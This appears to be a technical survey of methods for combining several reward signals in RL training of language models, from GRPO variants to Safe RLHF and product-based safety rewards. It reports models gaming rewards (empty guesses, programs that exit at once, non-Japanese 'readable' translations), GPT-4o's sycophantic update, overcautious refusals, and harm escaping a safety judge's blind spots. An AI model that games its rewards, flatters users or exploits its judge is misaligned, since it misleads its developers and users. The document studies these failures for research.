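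A combining rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged, as with an equal-weight sum. Assume that the rule also gives a higher value for one reward than for none, and at least as high a value for two as for one. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1 from any starting point, as long as $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. The proof compares the two actions case by case. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the auxiliary action always gets the value for one reward, while the primary action gets that same value with probability $\rho$ and the value for no rewards the rest of the time. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary action has the higher average advantage throughout training.

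Early progress can be misleading. Li and colleagues simulate the case in the table, starting with probabilities of 0.50 for the action that earns nothing, 0.05 for the auxiliary action and 0.45 for the primary one. The primary action becomes more likely at first, as the useless action dies out, but the auxiliary action later takes over. If the true reward is 0.9 times the primary signal plus 0.1 times the auxiliary one, it climbs towards 0.83, the value of the primary action, and then falls towards 0.19.

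Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what people want. If the true reward gives the signals weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, the primary action is better exactly when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. With $\rho = 0.9$, this means valuing correctness more than 10/9 times as much as brevity. For someone who values the two equally, the auxiliary action is better, so choosing it isn't reward hacking.

The theorem describes the limit of a long process, which for some settings takes a million simulated updates to reach. A more serious restriction is that neither action earns both rewards more often than the other. A short, correct solution would earn both more often, and if the policy could produce one reliably, the equal-weight sum would reward it most. The model therefore fits prompts where such solutions don't exist or the policy is too weak to find them.

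### Training runs with equal weights

Li and colleagues then trained real models, always with correctness as the primary reward. In the maths runs, they added one of two auxiliary rewards. The first was for responses under 200 tokens, which is compatible with correctness because short correct solutions exist. The second was for giving a negative number as the final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward imitates a grader flaw that favours wrong answers. The scores below are the chance that at least one of four attempts at an unseen problem is correct.

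| | Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | Qwen3-1.7B, negative | Qwen3-4B, brevity | Qwen3-4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Equal sum, no division by standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 0.174 | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.039 |
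| Each signal normalised first (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

When the brevity reward was added with equal weight, both models ended up writing nine-token responses that contained only a guess. When the other reward was added instead, nearly all their final answers were negative. Constraining the auxiliary signal failed in all four columns, and using only the lower of the two rewards failed in most of them.

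The optimisation worked, since the guessing policy scored clearly higher on the total its developers had chosen. On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, this policy, trained on the equal sum, was correct in 20.7% of responses and short in all of them, for an average sum of about 1.21. The policy trained on correctness alone was correct in 50.3% of responses and short in 19.9%, for an average sum of about 0.70.

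The same pattern appeared in programming, where the auxiliary reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or, in a stricter version, under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed. When the two rewards were summed equally, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.459 before training to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond limit and 0.108 with the 3-millisecond limit. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.593. Many of the models' programs exited immediately and solved nothing. The scores of two Llama models that rewarded negative answers also fell, from above 0.8 before training to below 0.1.

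Larger models did better with the brevity reward, but not with the flawed grader. Under the equal sum with brevity, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model in the study, briefly fell into nine-token guesses, then recovered and finished with 0.579 accuracy, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training. Its brevity threshold was also looser, at 512 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B fit its reasoning into the allowed 128 tokens and finished with an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 for correctness-only training. With the reward for negative answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept pace with its correctness-only run for most of training, then collapsed to 0.044 accuracy.

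These are hard tests. All the auxiliary rewards are synthetic, and no sensible developer would deliberately reward negative answers. The 200-token target was also severe, since Qwen3-4B's solutions averaged 310 tokens after correctness-only training, and only 11.8% of its responses were both correct and short enough. Most runs also omitted the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Adding one with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a weight of 1 stopped the models from learning much, but Li and colleagues did not test any weights in between.

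### Whether better weights would be enough

An obvious reply is that equal weights were a poor choice, since a small correction reverses the result in the worked case. With weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, the average reward is $0.1\,w_P + w_A$ for the auxiliary action and $0.91\,w_P + 0.1\,w_A$ for the primary action. The primary action has the higher average once $w_P$ is more than 10/9 of $w_A$, so giving correctness 53% of the total weight and brevity 47% would be enough.

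In real training, however, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B an auxiliary reward for negative answers, with weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for correctness-only training. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward prevented the collapse when that reward was for negative answers, but not when it was for brevity. A weight that is safe for one model or task may therefore be unsafe for another.

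This happens because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose a prompt is so hard that all eight responses are wrong, and only one is short enough to earn the auxiliary reward. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the rewards are one 0.1 and seven zeros. After rescaling, the short response has an advantage of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the reward. The weight matters only when a group contains both kinds of reward, which is rare on hard prompts.

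Li and colleagues calculated how low the auxiliary weight must be when no response can earn both rewards. At $\rho = 0.9$, any weight below the primary weight is low enough. At $\rho = 0.5$, it must be below about half the primary weight, or below 0.29 of it if the policy already favours the shortcut. At $\rho = 0.2$, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too high. A single global weight must be low enough for the hardest prompts in the training set, so in practice there may be no safe positive weight.

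In the Qwen3-1.7B run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reward for negative answers, the collapsed policy earns an average weighted reward of about 0.12, calculated from the accuracy and negative-answer rates that Li and colleagues report. The policy trained only on correctness would earn about 0.28. The weighted sum therefore ranked the two policies correctly, but GRPO still moved to the worse one. The rescaling caused the failure in this run, whereas with equal weights the sum itself is the cause.

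Results from Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the training algorithm matters a lot. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an equal-weight sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. With GRPO, its average accuracy on three sets of maths problems fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5%. With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that doesn't rescale rewards group by group, accuracy was 54.3% after training, though format and length scores were far lower than with GRPO. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward raised GRPO's accuracy to only 45.9%, still well below the untrained model.

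Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, should favour the primary objective more as the auxiliary weight falls. In the two-signal model, it selects the primary action whenever $w_A/w_P$ is below $\rho$. Li and colleagues ran it only with equal weights, for which the theorem predicts the collapse they saw. A run with a low auxiliary weight would have been a fairer test of the reply that better weights solve the problem. Prompts on which the policy almost never succeeds would still be a problem, because $\rho$ is close to zero for them and the auxiliary weight would have to be close to zero relative to the primary weight.

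### Normalising each signal separately

Some rewards dominate a sum merely because their values vary more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the total's. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

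Their method, MO-GRPO, applies GRPO's rescaling to each reward separately and adds the results:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(o_g) - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Here $o_g$ is one of the responses in a group and $K$ is the number of rewards. Each reward's correlation with the advantage becomes $1/\sqrt{K}$, or 0.71 in the example, whatever units the developer used.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 out of 1 for Japanese readability. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the GRPO-trained model's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the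 MO-GRPO-trained model. The damage varies by model. With Sarashina, a model from a different family, ordinary GRPO already won 66.0% of comparisons, and MO-GRPO raised that to 76.8%.

Liu and colleagues proposed a closely related method, GDPO, to address a different defect. Suppose GRPO samples two responses and scores each on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although in the second case the better response satisfies both aims. GDPO normalises each reward before adding, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that having more rewards does not make the updates larger.

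The maths runs rewarded accuracy and keeping to a length limit. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while under GDPO it kept rising. GDPO improved accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses short.

Normalising puts the signals on the same scale, but it doesn't give more weight to the one that matters. Suppose two of three responses are correct but long, and the third is short but wrong. The advantages for correctness are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and those for brevity are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. With equal weights, they sum to zero for each response. Liu and colleagues use the same split of rewards to illustrate the information that GDPO preserves, but adding the two lists removes that information. Li and colleagues prove that this cancellation happens whenever every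 response in a group earns exactly one of two rewards.

Separate normalisation can also amplify a shortcut. If one response in eight is short, it gets an advantage of about +2.5 for brevity, however little brevity matters. If none of the eight is correct, the correctness signal contributes nothing to offset this. MO-GRPO accordingly collapsed in all four maths columns of Li and colleagues' table. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO in general, and in simulations with $\rho = 0.9$ the method can stay with the primary action once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.18. MO-GRPO is a sound remedy for rewards on different scales, which was the problem Ichihara and colleagues had. Li and colleagues' two signals had the same scale but differed in how easy they were to earn.

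Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to learned human preferences, for which no answer checker exists. Their reward model compares responses along three learned axes instead of giving each response one score. The training method normalises each axis separately and lowers an axis's weight if the differences between responses start to concentrate on it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons with a fixed GPT-4 reference on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for response length, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a single-score reward model of the same size.

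The comparison changes the reward model, the normalisation and the weights together. The new reward model alone probably doesn't explain the result, because two older training methods had lower length-corrected win rates with it than with the ordinary one. Umer and colleagues also give a proof that their method resists exploitation of a single axis, but it assumes that the weighted losses on the other axes exceed the gain on the exploited one, which is the same as assuming that the exploit lowers the total.

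### Adjusting the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change its weights as training goes on. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), tracks each reward's recent average $\mu_i$, its spread $\sigma_i$ and its latest change $\Delta_i$. With the settings they used for maths, each reward gets a priority of

$$U_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\mathrm{softplus}\big(-5\Delta_i\big)$$

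where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the averages and $\mathrm{softplus}(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$, a smooth function that stays positive and grows with $x$. The first factor is large for a reward that lags behind the others, the second for one that varies a lot, and the third for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. AMRP then scales the priorities so that the weights average 1.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.3 and the format and length rewards both average 0.95, with no recent change in any of them. If we treat all three as all-or-nothing, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.7 and the others about 0.17 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length then earns about 2.7, while a wrong answer that satisfies both earns about 0.33. Under equal weights, the wrong answer would earn twice as much as the correct one.

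These results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over the three sets of maths problems. DRBO-delta is an earlier adaptive method that gives more weight to whichever rewards have improved most recently.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
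| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy and the lowest overall average of the three trained models. Yuan and colleagues explain that difficult problems need long reasoning, which often reaches the 3,000-token limit before the model can complete the required format, so the response loses both the format and length rewards. This is a good reason to accept those losses only for someone who already puts accuracy first. If format and length share the remaining weight equally, AMRP scores higher than fixed weights once accuracy has more than about 51% of the total weight. It scores lower under the equal weights used to train the fixed run.

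AMRP is not designed to treat accuracy as the main aim. It shifts weight to whichever reward is lagging, which in these tasks happened to be the important one. If the developers had added a difficult but trivial reward, AMRP would have favoured it in the same way. Developers can supply a standing preference, and Yuan and colleagues tried one that gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards. Average accuracy was 60.2%, no better than AMRP achieved without the preference.

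AMRP's gains over fixed weights vary widely. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, AMRP raised accuracy only from 15.9% to 18.6%. In question answering with citations, fixed weights led models to cite a relevant document without answering the question. One response cited a passage containing the correct answer, Rob Davies, but described a government department instead. AMRP raised Llama-3.1-8B's correctness on such questions from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. AMRP improved the average by about half a point when the three rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rose and fell together.

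The main results come from single runs, and 60.7% is the highest accuracy among the settings tried. The other settings scored 54.5% or higher, which still beats fixed weights but is sometimes below the untrained model's 55.9%. Yuan and colleagues leave safety training and strongly conflicting rewards to future work, so AMRP has not been tested on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

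### Paying for the extra only after the main aim

Liu and colleagues also found that an easy reward can dominate a hard one even after a large change in the weights. They recommend making the easy reward conditional, so that a response receives it only if its score on the hard reward reaches some threshold. Li and colleagues build on the same idea in trust-anchored gating. With correctness as the anchor, the training reward is

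$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds. With $\lambda = 1$, a response that is correct and short earns 1, one that is correct but long earns 0.5, and every wrong response earns 0. In the worked case, the auxiliary action now earns 0.10 on average and the primary action about 0.51.

The gate also works on the hard prompts where the weights failed. If all eight responses are wrong, their rewards are all zero, so a short response has no advantage for the rescaling to magnify. Li and colleagues prove that, with the gate, GRPO's average update in the two-signal model converges to the primary action from any starting point, for any positive $\lambda$ and $\rho$.

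On Qwen3-4B, the gated policy scored 0.581 with the brevity reward, compared with 0.220 for the equal-weight sum and 0.634 for correctness alone. Its responses were 44% shorter than those of the correctness-only policy. With the reward for negative answers, the gated policy matched correctness-only training. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference. The gate helped less on Llama-3.1-8B, where its accuracy with the brevity reward was 0.627, not much better than the equal-weight sum and far below the 0.766 from correctness alone.

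The gate doesn't stop a model from giving short, wrong answers, which made up 39% of the gated policy's responses on Qwen3-1.7B. These answers received no reward for being short, but long wrong answers would have received none either.

Li and colleagues also propose choosing the anchor automatically. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy moves from the original, and use the reward that moves the model least as the anchor. They reason that the original model almost never takes a shortcut, such as always giving the same negative number, so learning one requires a large shift. In every setting they tested, correctness moved the model least. The auxiliary rewards moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far on maths and 12 to 21 times as far on programming.

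This test measures how ordinary a behaviour already is, not how much it matters. It could therefore choose a trivial aim that requires almost no change in behaviour as the anchor over one that requires a big change. Li and colleagues accept that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. Developers who already know which aim comes first can skip the test and gate on that aim directly. The method assumes exactly one such aim, and Li and colleagues leave the case of several to later work.

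### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

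OpenAI says it trains its models on many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that the signals' relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

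This broadly resembles the failures that Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues produced on purpose. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and the harm appeared when OpenAI combined them. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

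OpenAI's account doesn't establish that adding rewards together caused the problem. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI doesn't give the weights, describe how it combines its signals, or report a comparison run without the thumbs ratings. It also doesn't show that approval was easier to earn than the primary reward, which the two-signal model requires. If users tend to reward flattery, the thumbs signal was itself a flawed measure of a good answer, and a policy trained on that signal alone would probably have learned to flatter too.

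## The view that some objectives need priority, not a weight

In a weighted sum, a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no upper limit, so enough helpfulness can offset any finite amount of harm. People who hold this view think safety should limit how far a model can go to be helpful.

Suppose a user asks how to set off a firework charge from a distance. Either a display technician or someone building a bomb might ask this. The model has three possible responses, each with illustrative scores between 0 and 1 for helpfulness ($h$) and safety ($s$). The cost $c = 1-2s$ converts the safety score into a measure of harm, and a response with a cost above zero counts as harmful.

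| | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Cost $c$ | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 1.25 |
| General overview | 0.4 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.15 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the detailed instructions win. The overview wins when the safety weight is between 1.2 and 1.6, and the bare refusal wins above that. Only this narrow range gives the sensible result, and the range differs from prompt to prompt. If the detailed instructions scored 0.45 for safety, which is still on the harmful side, the overview would not win at any weight, because the instructions would win below about 1.8 and the refusal would win above that.

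A very large weight on safety amounts to strict priority, under which no gain in helpfulness justifies any loss of safety, so the model should always refuse. Most proposals therefore require only that a response be safe enough, and favor the most helpful response that meets this requirement.

### A limit with an adjustable penalty

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate aims from the start. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for each aim. The workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

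A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model $C$ from the harmlessness rankings. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can't support a limit, because it fixes only the differences between scores and so has no meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues supplied one by adding a term to the cost model's loss for each labelled answer:

$$-\log \sigma\big(l \cdot C(x,y)\big)$$

Here $l$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The term pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

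Ideally, training would maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. In the firework example, this would rule out the detailed instructions and select the overview. But reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

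where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Many other methods make the same relaxation, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025).

To enforce the limit, they use the Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty whose size can change:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

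$J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives the second update as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. The penalty grows while the average cost is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

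In the firework example, with $h$ as the reward and $d$ set to zero, the detailed instructions are worth $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ at $\lambda = 0.5$, and the overview is worth $0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65$. The policy moves towards the instructions, the average cost rises above zero, and $\lambda$ increases. At $\lambda = 0.7$ the overview is worth more, 0.75 to 0.65, so the cost falls below zero and $\lambda$ decreases. The balance is at $\lambda = 0.6$, where the two responses are worth the same. The best policy that meets the limit gives each response half the time. Its average cost is zero, even though the detailed instructions, half of its responses, are harmful.

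Setting $d$ to 0.5 would fix the problem on this prompt, because the overview would then be the best policy. However, the real average covers all the training prompts, so very safe answers to other prompts can still offset a harmful answer to this one.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model that readily gave harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before the training and 2.45% after three rounds. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round added new labels, and the last two added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

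The comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the constraint. The researchers trained policies on $R - \nu C$ for seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 judged those policies to have improved on the starting model less than Safe RLHF did.

This doesn't quite show that a constraint beats a weight. Whenever $\lambda$ stops changing, the objective is a weighted sum with $\lambda$ as the weight, and a developer who guessed that number could have used it from the start. In practice, a constraint helps because developers don't have to guess $\lambda$ and because $\lambda$ can change during training. Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. The choice of which signal to constrain also matters.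 Li and colleagues' constrained runs collapsed, but they had constrained the auxiliary signal.

*MidPO* (2025), which proposes a rival to Safe RLHF, gives two examples of errors that an average can hide. On a safe request, Safe RLHF was so cautious that its answer scored −4.25 for helpfulness, compared with 2.7 for MidPO's. On an unsafe request, Safe RLHF produced harmful content. Two selected cases don't show how often these errors happen, but a limit on average cost allows both.

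### Rare but severe harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, which can hide a rare but very harmful response. If 99 responses each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero. They instead compare whole distributions of cost. Each policy's responses are sorted from least to most harmful, and $Q_\pi(q)$ is the cost at position $q$, so only the worst 1% of responses have a cost above $Q_\pi(0.99)$. They aim for the trained policy to have a cost no higher than the reference policy's at every position, including the worst. Developers can also give more weight to the harmful end.

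The constraint they actually train on is weaker than this aim:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The subscript plus means only improvements count, $w$ sets how much each position matters, and $\kappa$ is the required total improvement. A policy could meet this requirement by improving greatly on mild cases while getting worse on severe ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires such reversals to vanish, which they say typically happens near the end of training.

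They trained Qwen2.5-3B with the same reward and cost models for every method. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, and 93% after Safe RLHF. The new method reached 97% when it weighted only the worst responses, but 92% with equal weights and 88% when it targeted a single position in the distribution. Compared with Safe RLHF, the version that reached 97% had lower costs among its worst responses, but a higher average cost and fewer wins on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests absent from training, GPT-4o-mini preferred this version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Concentrating on severe cases seems to help somewhat, though the cost model used to measure the percentage of safe responses also supplied the training signal.

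*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses another weakness, that a policy may meet its limit only by luck. The method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests the finished model's safety. This gives more confidence that the average is within bounds, but the average can be within bounds even if a few outputs are disastrous.

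### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a simpler rule for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for safety-related prompts of

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Both scores are between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows OpenAI's written policy has $s_i = 1$, one that severely violates it has $s_i = 0$, and one with minor or borderline violations falls in between. In the firework example, the products are 0.25 for the detailed instructions, 0.30 for the overview and zero for the bare refusal, so the overview scores highest.

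The limit exists because helpfulness, $h$, can't exceed 1. A response with a safety score of 0.25 can therefore never receive a reward above 0.25, and a severe violation receives zero however useful it is. For less severe violations, helpfulness can still outweigh some harm. If the detailed instructions scored 0.45 for safety, their product would be 0.45 and they would beat the overview.

The formula also gives safety no formal priority, because swapping $h$ and $s$ changes nothing. A useless refusal and a dangerous answer both earn zero, so training on those two alone would not favor the refusal, whereas trust-anchored gating with safety as the anchor would. OpenAI avoids the tie by counting indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, as helpfulness. A refusal that does this well can earn a high reward, which partly answers the complaint that strict safety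 rules produce needless refusals.

Graded scores matter here too. When each score is either 0 or 1, their product equals the lower of the two. Li and colleagues found that rewarding only the lower score failed in most of their maths runs, where few responses could score 1 on both.

The method replaced training that taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, trained in the older way, gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about fireworks, but refused the same request when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the neutral wording, and offered safety standards and other help instead.

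Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues ran two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with a model grading the responses. In the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts, whose purpose is unclear, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

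The two products differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the other comparison is more informative. It used two models similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the rest, except for a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which scores general safety advice one point higher than a bare refusal, the lowest-scoring response.

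Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated more helpful than its counterpart | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns, the matched pair, support the new method as a whole but are weaker evidence for multiplying the scores. OpenAI changed the demonstrations that the model first learned from as well as the reward, and the baseline was refusal training, so neither comparison shows whether a well-chosen sum of the same two scores would have done worse. The results apply only to GPT-5, and OpenAI may have trained later models differently.

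### A soft minimum

Multiplying many scores together is harder to manage, because one zero cancels everything. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, propose a method that can handle more than a dozen signals. Like GDPO, it first normalises each signal within the group, giving a standard score $Z_j$ for signal $j$. Where GDPO in effect averages these scores, RVPO takes a soft minimum:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

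$M$ is the number of signals. When $k$ is close to zero, the result is roughly the ordinary average. As $k$ grows, the result approaches the lowest score, so high scores on the other signals compensate less for it.

If a group contains one of each firework response, the results are:

| | $Z$ for helpfulness | $Z$ for safety | Average | Soft minimum, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.06 | −1.09 | −0.02 | −0.75 |
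| General overview | −0.13 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Bare refusal | −0.93 | 0.87 | −0.03 | −0.59 |

Averaging gives the three responses almost equal scores, while the soft minimum clearly favours the overview. For the detailed instructions, the soft minimum puts about 99% of the weight on safety, the weaker signal, and for the bare refusal it puts about 97% on helpfulness. RVPO therefore prioritises whichever signal is weaker and gives safety no special status.

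Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking schemes. Each entry below gives the score at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
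| Weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.232 / 0.039 |
| Average of normalised signals (GDPO) | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Lowest normalised signal only | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

At the best checkpoint, the soft minimum tied with the strongest alternative in the table at 3B and was only slightly ahead at 7B and 14B. It had a larger advantage by the end of training, when its scores had usually fallen less, though at 7B using the judge's single overall score worked about as well. On a separate tool-calling task, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO but ended with about the same accuracy.

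The results depend heavily on $k$. Montero and colleagues raised it gradually from 0.5 to 2 during training. In a single 7B run, starting at 1 instead of 0.5 lowered the final score from 0.204 to zero. They chose the schedule using HealthBench itself, which may inflate the 7B result.

Developers who want to favour one criterion can multiply its normalised score by a weight, but this worked poorly with RVPO's soft minimum. In single runs at 7B with these weights, RVPO finished at 0.078 and GDPO at 0.213, which is slightly above unweighted RVPO. So a weighted average may be enough if developers already know their priorities and apply the weights after normalising. None of these experiments tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the evidence for RVPO as a safety method is indirect.

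A low score can also come from a bad judge. When Montero and colleagues randomised half the labels for one criterion, its share of the total weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times when only the lowest signal counted. They found no measurable effect on HealthBench scores.

### When the safety judge is wrong

Each of these methods relies on a model's estimate of how safe a response is. If the judge in the firework example overrated the detailed instructions by only 0.1, their safety score would be 0.35 and the product of their scores would exceed the overview's. If the judge missed the danger entirely, the instructions would receive the full reward. How much this matters in practice depends on whether training drives the policy towards responses that the judge overrates.

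Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They treat a verdict as confident when Jev gives it a probability of at least 93%. A stronger judge can check the uncertain cases, but nobody checks the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes as safe, which form its blind spot. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one in the same test.

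Training can leave harm in the judge's blind spot in two ways. Under *concentration*, missed harm falls, but more slowly than the harm the judge catches. For example, if caught harm falls from 10% of responses to 1% and missed harm falls from 1.5% to 0.5%, missed harm rises from 13% to 33% of all harm. Under *escape*, the amount of missed harm grows. Its share can rise in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is by whether the amount of missed harm falls or grows.

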